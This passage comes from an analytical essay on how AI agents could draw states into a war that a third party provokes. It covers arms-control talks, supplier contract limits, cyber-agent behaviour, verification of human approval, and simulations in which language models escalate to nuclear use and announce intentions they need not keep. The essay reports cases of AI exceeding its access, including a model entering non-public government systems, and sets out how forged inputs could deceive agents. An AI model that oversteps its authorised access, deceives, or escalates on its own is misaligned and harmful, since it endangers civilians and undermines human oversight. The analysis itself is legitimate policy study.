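The United States and China will have opportunities to reach an understanding. Xinhua reported that they would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, however, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position is compatible with a private understanding with one rival, but it would be harder for Trump to reconcile with a detailed, published one.

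### The summits on responsible military AI

A wider group of governments has been trying to agree on principles since 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Governments can choose whether to endorse the declarations these summits produce. Around 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's short call to action.

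South Korea hosted the next summit in September 2024 and offered a more specific "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint called for appropriate human involvement in the use of military AI and contained the passage on nuclear weapons that China would not accept in that form. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, but about 30 governments at the summit did not, including China.

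The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, won less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and both the United States and China declined to sign this time. The declaration made modest, non-binding requests that governments affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, keep clear chains of command, assess risks and test their systems. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but afraid of restricting themselves while their adversaries did not.

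For preventing a war between large powers, the fall in signatures matters less than which countries are missing. C is unlikely to try to exploit a chain of command in Portugal or Canada. The declarations may still be useful to defence ministry officials who want testing and clear responsibility and need a document to cite. But they have not yet given any state reason to believe that a rival's agents will wait for approval.

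### Losing the word "negotiate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only forum that could produce binding rules with the military powers taking part. It is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers through separate protocols, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating a protocol on them. These conferences take place about every five years. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour at the halfway point, though JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

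The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of the drafting. The table shows what happened to the mandate, starting with the October proposals that Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

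| Stage | What the text would have told states to do |
|---|---|
| October, proposal by seven states | Negotiate a protocol in 25 days of talks and submit a draft in 2027 |
| 23 October, draft by a committee chair | Negotiate a protocol in 15 days of talks a year and finish a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November | Possibly "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
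| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. It had already blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday. On the substance, Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons well enough, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Most other governments thought that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

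A group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should bind them. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross disagreed. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement during the conference, had urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, and afterwards it said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that serious governments would have to pursue rules elsewhere. They have enough support to do so, since 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution on 29 October. A treaty adopted elsewhere would be quicker, but Russia and the United States probably would not join, so it would not bind them.

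Even the protocol that the majority wanted might have left C's route open. The CCW is part of humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight once they are fighting. Under that law, an attack must have a military target and must not cause excessive harm to civilians. An attack on an early-warning radar on a hill in B, with nobody living nearby, easily meets both requirements. The attack is unlawful because A had no right to attack B, which is a matter for the UN Charter. A protocol that required a person to approve every target would help prevent catalytic war, though that would not be its purpose, while one that only required autonomous weapons to tell soldiers from civilians would not help.

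### Limits written by the supplier

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to limit military use of its AI by contract. It had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified American networks. Its terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy requiring the department to put "any lawful use" into its contracts. Anthropic would not drop its exclusions, and Hegseth gave it until the evening of 27 February to do so.

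Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's case the day before the deadline. He supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop, might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current models were "simply not reliable enough to power" them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

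The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use AI for either purpose, but it rejected a supplier's right to forbid such uses. Officials argued that elected governments and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask whether a company's terms allow the next step. A defence official told the Washington Post that Amodei, when asked about an incoming nuclear missile, had suggested that the military call Anthropic to work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

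Both arguments have merit. It would be strange for the limits on a country's use of force to depend on which vendor won the contract, and a company can change its terms more quietly than a parliament can change a law. On the other hand, requiring use to be "lawful" ruled out little, because no American statute prohibits fully autonomous weapons and the directive that governs them permits them after review. A manufacturer also has an ordinary commercial right to refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers the product unfit for.

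About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. After the deadline, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

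OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal upheld human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. The published terms allow all lawful uses but bar the military from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". There could be few such cases, because Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment but does not require a human to control each engagement.

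OpenAI gave two reasons to think its terms were stronger than they looked. First, the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, which the company reads to mean that a later secretary could not loosen the terms by rewriting the directive. Second, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved. A drone needs software on board to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, so the company argued that a cloud model could not run a fully autonomous weapon.

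The cloud restriction is a technical barrier, and it is harder to reinterpret than a clause. But it does little to prevent catalytic war, because the agent that C wants to deceive doesn't have to run on a drone, and a cyber operation doesn't require one. The agent can run in a data centre, compare intelligence reports, and send an order over a link that still works in the first hour of a crisis.

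The episode shows that a single supplier's refusal is a weak limit, since the government had a replacement the same evening. A limit shared by every capable supplier would be stronger, but anyone could still download open models, and no supplier's terms bind Russia or China. Neither company's terms would have prevented a strike that an officer approved on forged evidence, because a weapon that an officer must approve is not fully autonomous.

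### Cyber operations and unplanned borders

Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The rules for these capabilities are mostly secret, and what the public knows comes from a leak, a few speeches and some statutes.

President Obama signed the leaked directive, known as PPD-20, in 2012, and the Guardian published it the following year. It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, serious damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy and significant retaliation against the United States. It also generally required the consent of any country where the operation would have effects, except in self-defence or military action that the president had approved. The directive was close to the authority limit described earlier, because it sorted operations by how other states might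 respond.

Military officers complained that approval took too long. In 2018 Trump replaced the directive with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Congress also helped in 2018 by confirming that secret military cyber operations were a normal military activity and by authorising the Pentagon to respond in foreign networks to sustained campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The defence secretary must tell Congress about a sensitive operation within 48 hours after it happens.

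The public does not know how far down the chain of command the authority now goes, or whether a person must approve each target or only the mission. The second question matters most for agents. Approving only the mission works reasonably well for human operators, because a team with permission to disrupt a group of hackers will normally notice when the trail leads into a hospital or a foreign ministry, and will ask before going on.

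An agent with the same mission could cross a border without an order or a malfunction. Suppose A tells its agent to find the source of an intrusion and stop it. The agent traces the traffic to a server, breaks in, finds that the intruder controls it from another machine, and follows the connection. It may not have reliable information about which country it has reached, because network addresses indicate location only roughly and cloud companies move their customers' work between data centres. Unless someone has told it to stop at borders, its task gives it no reason to do so. C could exploit this by running its intrusion through a computer inside B's air-defence network, so that A's agent breaks into that network to stop it.

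Even without AI, malicious software can spread further than its makers intended. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It copied itself from machine to machine and disabled the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and parts of Russia's own oil company Rosneft. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya spread by a fixed method, which defenders could study and block, whereas an AI agent can look for another way in when the first one fails. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model under test had submitted malicious code to a real software project, which shows that such systems can act against outsiders nobody asked them to attack.

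The law gives B little guidance on how to respond. Most governments accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force under the UN Charter if its effects resemble those of a bomb, but they disagree about lesser intrusions. France regards an unauthorised penetration of its systems as a possible violation of its sovereignty, while Britain has said that it sees no separate rule of sovereignty that such an act would break. If A's agent disables a server in B for an hour, one government in B's position might file a complaint and another might claim the right to take countermeasures. If the server supports missile warning, B's officers will not wait for legal advice before responding.

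A could reduce this danger by listing the networks an agent may enter, rather than the usual list of those it must avoid, and having the agent treat every other machine as foreign until a person has checked it. The list would include A's own networks and those of allies that have consented. The drawback is considerable, because intruders move between servers in minutes and a defender who stops at each one to ask permission will often lose them.

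## Why speed favours delegation, and what could reduce the pressure

Asking permission takes time, so a military deciding whether to let a machine fire without it has to know its time budget. This is the minutes or seconds left for a decision after allowing for the time needed to detect an attack, pass on the warning and carry out the response. For some attacks the budget is close to zero. But the response needed that quickly is usually to shoot something down, whereas a third party that wants a war between A and B needs A to strike B.

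### Minutes and seconds

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A president who wants to launch land-based missiles before the enemy's warheads destroy them has only part of that time to decide. Detecting and confirming the attack takes about five minutes, because satellites need a minute or so to see the heat of the enemy's rocket engines and warning officers spend several more comparing sensors. Reaching the president and a few advisers might take another five. After the decision, the launch sequence takes up to five minutes, and the missiles need perhaps three more to get clear. That leaves about 12 minutes to decide in a good case. In the false alarm that Burr describes, Carter would have had between three and seven.

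Submarines can come much closer. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that missiles from Soviet submarines off the East Coast could have destroyed the White House in six or eight minutes. Detection and the launch sequence would use up nearly all of that time.

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Over intercontinental distances they don't arrive much sooner than ballistic missiles, but they fly lower, so the curve of the earth hides them from ground radar for longer. A missile gliding 30 kilometres up at five times the speed of sound covers 1,000 kilometres in about eleven minutes. A ground radar near the target would first detect it about 700 kilometres away, less than eight minutes before it arrived.

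Drones are slow, but their number makes them difficult to handle. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone covers three kilometres a minute, so a radar that detects it ten kilometres away gives a little over three minutes' warning. An officer could deal with one drone in that time, but if a hundred arrive within two minutes, the officer has just over a second for each. Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in a single night in September 2025.

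A cyberattack may leave no time to respond. According to Andy Greenberg's reporting for Wired, NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Intruders who work by hand are slower and may spend months inside a network before they do any damage.

| Attack | Time from launch or detection to effect | Time left for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes from launch | 3 to 12 minutes |
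| Missile from a submarine near the coast | 6 to 8 minutes from launch | About a minute, or none |
| Hypersonic missile fired from 1,000 km | Under 8 minutes from radar detection | 1 or 2 minutes |
| Swarm of 100 drones | About 3 minutes from detection | About a second per drone |
| Self-spreading malicious software | Under a minute | None |

These estimates are rounded and vary with distance and equipment. The three missile rows are for a defender that wants to launch its own missiles before the attacker's land. A defender that can absorb the attack before responding has far more time.

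### What has to happen that fast

In the last two rows, a machine has to shoot down the drones or disconnect the infected computers before a person can approve the action. Both are defensive steps on A's own territory or network, and the authority limit described earlier permits them.

Striking B is a separate decision, and it rarely has the same deadline. Destroying the base that launched the drones doesn't stop those already in the air, and the base will still be there the next day. After the mine explosion in 1988, the United States took four days to choose its response, and the delay did it very little harm.

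In exceptional cases, a strike on another country is urgent. A mobile rocket launcher can fire, drive off and fire again from somewhere else, so if A waits an hour, it may lose the target and the next salvo may kill people. In a cyber operation, the intruder's server may be empty by the time an officer has read the request. The deadline is shortest for a missile force that cannot survive an attack, since its owner must use it within minutes or lose it. The argument for delegating strikes rests on these cases. Counting drone interceptions as well makes it look much stronger than it is, because shooting down a drone over one's own country doesn't require authority to bomb another.

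### When waiting is worth the loss

A simple inequality shows when A should act at once. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real. If the attack is real and A waits, A suffers an extra loss, *W*, such as a launcher that gets away or a base that B destroys. If the warning is false and A acts, it suffers a loss, *F*, which includes the people it kills for nothing and whatever B does in return. Acting at once is better only if

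*pW* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *W*). If a mistaken strike on B would be ten times as bad as a late one, *p* must exceed 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

In the earlier example, A could be about 95 percent confident in its warning if nobody was forging evidence. The expected loss would then be 0.95*W* from waiting and 0.05 × 10*W*, or 0.5*W*, from acting, so A should act. Allowing for C as a possible deceiver lowers A's confidence to about 72 percent. The expected loss is then 0.72*W* from waiting and 2.8*W* from acting, so A should wait.

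The threshold depends heavily on what A proposes to do.

| Action | Loss if the warning is false, compared with the loss from delay | Confidence needed to act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fire interceptors at uncrewed rockets | One-tenth | 9% |
| Destroy a launcher in B | 10 times | 91% |
| Destroy a missile-warning radar in B | 100 times | 99% |

The ratios are invented, but their order is hard to dispute. An agent can sensibly fire interceptors at 9 percent confidence, but bombing a neighbouring state at that level would be disastrous. It is therefore a serious mistake to give an agent a single confidence threshold for all its weapons.

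The inequality assumes that waiting reveals the error, but often it won't. Suppose a false warning has probability *r* of coming to light during the delay, and A will strike at the end of the delay if it has found nothing wrong. Waiting then prevents only a fraction *r* of mistaken strikes, and A should act at once if *pW* > *r*(1 − *p*)*F*. With 72 percent confidence and *F* at ten times *W*, waiting is worthwhile only if *r* is above about 26 percent. A rule that requires a pause therefore also needs to specify an independent source for people to check during it.

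An agent could apply the inequality itself, faster than any officer could, but somebody has to supply *F*, which measures how bad it would be to hit B by mistake. That depends on whether B's president faces an election, whether the two countries are about to sign a ceasefire, and who is standing near the radar, so a designer who sets *F* in peacetime is guessing. *F* can also rise sharply in a crisis, just when the pressure to act quickly is greatest.

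### Two states that fear each other's machines

A's decision also depends on what it expects B to do. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines "are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) uses his question to describe an "arms race in speed". Each side may hand decisions to machines even though it would rather not, because it fears that the other already has.

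The race can be modelled as a game in which each state either requires a person to approve strikes or delegates them to agents. In each cell, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B requires approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these numbers, A does better by delegating whether or not B does. If B requires approval, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B delegates, A gets 2 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2, when both could have had 3 by requiring approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting B doesn't help, because A would still gain by delegating even if it were certain that B would require approval.

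Suppose the payoff for delegating alone is 2.5 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. The lower figure would be right if being slightly faster gave A little advantage, or if A counted the danger that C could trick its agent into the wrong war. Mutual restraint is now stable, because a state that trusts its rival to keep human officers in charge gets 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by delegating. But mutual delegation is stable too, since a state whose rival has delegated gets 2 by following and only 1 by holding out. Which outcome they reach depends on what each believes about the other. With these numbers, A does better keeping human approval only if it thinks the chance that B does the same is more than two-thirds.

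People who say fear drives the race are describing the second game, often without realising it, and that game offers more hope. Fear alone can't produce a prisoner's dilemma. For that, a state must gain a real advantage from being the only one to delegate, and the advantage must outweigh the danger of its agent's mistakes.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states that repeatedly face the choice of whether to delegate can sustain restraint if each would respond to the other's delegation by delegating too. But each has to notice when the other delegates. A state can change who approves its agents' strikes overnight by changing a setting, whereas missile silos take years to build and other states can watch the construction.

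There is some evidence against the idea of a race. In 2021, CNAS described military spending on AI as modest and thought that armed forces were adopting AI about as gradually as they had adopted computers. Spending has grown since then, so the description of it as modest is out of date. CNAS's warning about testing has held up better. A state that expects its rival to field a new system soon may shorten its own trials, which gives the rival a reason to do the same, and this pressure is greatest just before and during wars. Both sides would then have agents that are easier for C to deceive.

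### Combat faster than thought

Some American writers use the word "hyperwar" for fighting too fast for people to follow, and Chinese military scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" at which fighting reaches that speed. The argument is that an army wins by observing, deciding and acting before its enemy can. If machines do this in seconds and officers take minutes, the side that waits for officers will always be responding to a situation that no longer exists. It may lose its air defences and command posts before anyone has approved a reply. Human approval would then not prevent defeat, and it would hardly slow the fighting, because the enemy's machines would keep fighting.

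Much of the case for delegation is right for combat already under way. A force that needs human approval for every drone it shoots down will lose to one that doesn't. One objection to delegation has also weakened. CNAS wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." Today's agents handle vague orders much better, although anyone who controls what they read may still be able to mislead them.

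But the argument is about how to fight a war, and it doesn't show that a machine should be able to start one. Once fighting begins, A has to win thousands of quick engagements, but it has to decide only once whether to attack a state it is at peace with. Speed also creates risks. CNAS warns that minor accidents could become catastrophic before people had time to intervene, and that a war would be harder to end if machines fought faster than people can respond.

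Financial markets have faced a smaller version of this problem. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes. American regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of shares whose prices moved too sharply. Because the exchange paused everyone at once, no trader had to take the risk of pausing alone. States have no higher authority to impose a pause on them, so they would have to agree on one themselves, such as a limit on AI agents' authority that both sides observe.

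### Lost communications

Advocates of delegation can also point out that an enemy could disarm an agent that waits for approval just by jamming its link. Schwartz and Horowitz, who firmly oppose automating nuclear launches, still think more autonomy can make drones less vulnerable to electronic warfare, provided it has appropriate safeguards.

Armed forces can meet most of this need without giving up approval. An officer can approve a strike on a particular runway before the drone takes off, and the drone can then fly on through the jamming with a key that works only for that runway and expires in an hour. It can't choose a different target in B after losing contact. A commander can also place approving officers closer to the fighting, so that someone entitled to decide remains if the capital is lost.

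A could still lose so many of its leaders and communication links that nobody could approve a strike. During the Cold War, governments prepared for this by giving some commanders permission in advance, with mixed results. If A gave an AI agent the same permission, C could again set off a strike by jamming A's communications.

### Automated retaliation as a threat

A state may also want a machine to retaliate in order to deter attack. An enemy may hope to escape punishment by killing the state's leaders in the first minutes of a war, and a system that can retaliate without them removes that hope. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, for this purpose. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the top leadership, it passed launch authority to a more junior official on duty. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system,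 because a more powerful or faster enemy might otherwise expect to strike before a president can respond.

Automation may make offensive threats more believable too. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine that launches automatically removes the chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that the Russian military controlled the weapons in the usual way, and others read that a computer would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

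Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made the parliamentarians nine points more likely to support backing down, even though on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have felt less sure about what a computer would do and known that they couldn't bargain with one.

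Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the effect is modest, and a nine-point difference among about a hundred parliamentarians is weak evidence by itself. Respondents were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to persuade its enemies of that, which would be hard because it would have good reason to bluff and would not want to show them the software. The experiment does show why a reckless government might be tempted by such a system.

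The threat of an automatic launch is effective because no leader can stop it, but that also makes catalytic war possible. If Russia's computer launches when its sensors detect a NATO intervention, anyone who can trigger a false detection can start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a hostile state or group could hack such a system to set its enemies against each other. Perimeter, despite its reputation as fully automatic, left the last step to an official who could question whether the attack was real.

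A state that fears losing its leaders can deter an attack more safely by having forces that the attack can't destroy and deciding in advance which surviving official may order their use.

### Forces that can afford to wait

Schwartz and Horowitz regard stronger second-strike forces, which can retaliate after absorbing an attack, as the surest protection against an automated nuclear threat. Such forces would also give a state that fears a disarming attack less reason to automate its own response.

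Survivable forces reduce *W*, the amount A would lose by waiting. If *W* is halved, a mistaken strike becomes twenty times as bad as a late one, and the confidence A needs to act at once rises from 91 percent to just over 95 percent. A's confidence without a deceiver was slightly below 95 percent before rounding, so A should now wait even if it does not know about C.

Survivable forces also help in the race, because a state that can absorb an attack has less to fear from keeping human approval when its rival delegates. In the second version of the game, suppose that such forces raise A's payoff from 1 to 1.8 when A requires approval and B delegates. To keep human approval, A then needs to see only a 29 percent chance that B will do the same, instead of 67 percent. If the payoff rises above 2, A should keep human approval whatever B does. A government can make its forces more survivable without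 its rival's agreement.

Making nuclear forces more likely to survive a first strike carries its own dangers. China is on course to go from roughly 600 nuclear warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Beijing can describe this as making sure that enough survive a first strike, while Washington may see preparations for one. Hiding and dispersing forces is less alarming than adding warheads, though a sudden dispersal during a tense week can itself look like preparation for war. Most of the forces that matter to a conventional provocation are also hard to protect. Large radars need a clear view, and warning satellites follow predictable orbits. Spare radars and satellites would help more than armour, because a state that lost one could then repair or replace it rather than treat the loss as a reason to launch.

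### Proving that a person approved

If A could show B that A's agents wait for a person's approval, B would have less reason to delegate. A could start with the log that an authority limit requires. It would be unlikely to give B a record of its military operations, but it could seal the log and open parts of it later.

The method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. Every midnight, A calculates a hash of the day's log and sends it to B, which learns nothing about A's operations from it. Suppose A's drone hits a truck in B on Tuesday. On Thursday, A shows Tuesday's log to investigators whom both sides accept. They calculate the hash themselves, and if it matches the one B already has, A has not rewritten the log since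 Tuesday night.

A matching hash doesn't show that the log was accurate when A wrote it. A could run other agents that log nothing, or have a program press the approve button in an officer's name. The method is also too slow for the first hour of a crisis, since each day's hash doesn't exist until midnight. More frequent hashes would reduce that delay. The method would be most useful after a single strike, when B is deciding whether to answer with a larger one and A needs stronger evidence than its own word.

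Inspectors could also check equipment. On a missile, they might confirm that the firing circuit stays open until someone turns a physical key, and that no wiring lets the agent bypass the key. A cyber weapon has no such circuit, because the agent, the safeguard and the weapon are all software.

Software is hard to inspect because A can load a different version an hour after the inspectors leave, and a drone that waits for approval looks identical to one that doesn't. Showing B the source code could also show B how to defeat the system, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to refuse. They consider a ban on automated nuclear launch extremely hard and perhaps impossible to verify. A modern agent's behaviour also depends more on billions of numbers set during training than on its source code, and engineers can't read those numbers the way they read a program. Inspectors could test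 the agent, but they would learn only how it behaved in those tests.

If A's forces answer every probe within two seconds, B can infer that no person is approving the answers. A slow reply is weaker evidence that a person is involved, since A can program a delay. Still, a state that wanted others to believe that people approve its responses could make a habit of responding visibly slowly to minor incidents, which would be convincing because it would put the state at some disadvantage.

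Schwartz and Horowitz favour a formal treaty on nuclear launch, even though compliance would be hard to verify, and want signatories to write its rule into domestic law. A government that broke the treaty would then also have to break its own law and trust many officials to keep the secret. This safeguard would work better in countries where officials leak and courts are independent, which makes it difficult to rely on in an agreement between the United States and China.

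### The US–China incident channel

A and B could also talk. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Xinhua confirmed them for China the next day (*Urgent*, 2026). Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

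Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps rivals take to make themselves easier for each other to understand. They do not limit what either country may build, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. A channel can still help without enforcement when A's officers are trying to find out whether B has really fired.

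In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's personal records were accessed, and Australia is an American ally. If a model had entered a Chinese air-defence network instead, Chinese officers would have seen an intrusion from the United States. A prompt call might have persuaded them that nobody had ordered it.

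Bessent wants the channel to cover non-state actors in cyberspace as well as runaway agents. He told CNBC in September that he hoped to discuss protocols for the main AI risks, including these two. The non-state actors would include a terrorist group or criminal gang in the position of C. His statement is the closest either government has publicly come to describing the channel as protection against a provoked war.

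Almost everything else about it is unsettled. Neither government has specified who would answer, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warned that one side could still misread a technical event as an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond. Even the name differs, with the Americans calling the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Chinese statements referring to AI.

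The difference in names could matter. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own SI models, and a targeting agent on a border drone may not count as super intelligence. Also, if C feeds false tracks into A's radar network, A's models are working normally, so A would see an attack by B rather than an incident to report. The channel would help only if A could also use it to ask B whether it was attacking, and if someone there could find out within the time budget.

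So far, finance and trade officials have led the work. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated the outline, and the first dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. One advantage of those consultations is that they are held regularly and have continued through several quarrels. But an officer who has to rule out an attack at 02:15 needs a counterpart who can phone a missile brigade, and trade officials can't do that. Tying the channel to trade also exposes it to trade disputes. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

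The two sides had scheduled their next exchange for November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the summit, Bessent said the two sides would use the talks to share methods of testing advanced models and create the direct alert channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC after the summit that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The channel appears neither in Xinhua's account of the meeting nor in AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, and a caption in it still described the next round as due that month. The two presidents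 had agreed on the channel, but at the start of December there was no published sign that anyone was on duty to answer it.

Military duty officers would have to staff a working channel around the clock, with interpreters, and test it every day. Each side would need a way to confirm that a message came from the other, because C might send a forged alert. The governments would also need to agree that an unanswered call proves nothing. In 2022, Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the military hotline to explain its stray missile. If silence counted as evidence of guilt, C could make one side look guilty just by cutting the line.

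A message that really comes from B could still be false. B could attack one of A's radars on purpose and then blame a runaway agent, hoping to escape retaliation. A could not check the story in the ten minutes that mattered. If B had been sending hashes of its logs every hour, A could at least demand to see the relevant entries afterwards, and B would know this when deciding whether to lie.

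## How models and human approvers behave under deadlines

Sealed logs and hotlines could help A prove that a person approved a strike. That proof matters only if the person is less likely to start a war by mistake than an AI model deciding alone. Researchers have tested models in simulated crises and people in laboratory tasks. Officers have also faced such decisions in real life, and the timing of three of those decisions is known in some detail.

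### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in total.

On every turn, each player assessed the crisis, predicted the other's next move and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Each also announced what it intended to do, and could lie about it. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted them from the "escalation ladder" that Herman Kahn published in 1965.

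In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for use against military forces. All-out nuclear war was rare. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position.

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set an earlier turn on which the crisis would end, and the side that was behind at that point lost.

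| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

The columns of wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.

The deadline affected GPT-5.2 most. In games without one, it usually announced restraint, acted with restraint and lost. It used nuclear weapons in about one in six of those games, but in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn before the deadline, chose a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets.

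Claude typically escalated as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, with or without a deadline, and never chose all-out war. It lost more deadline games because it misjudged its opponent. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack and won. Gemini was erratic with or without a deadline. It was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, which it did once, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

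Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. The player responsible knew the escalation was accidental, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less severe action that an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

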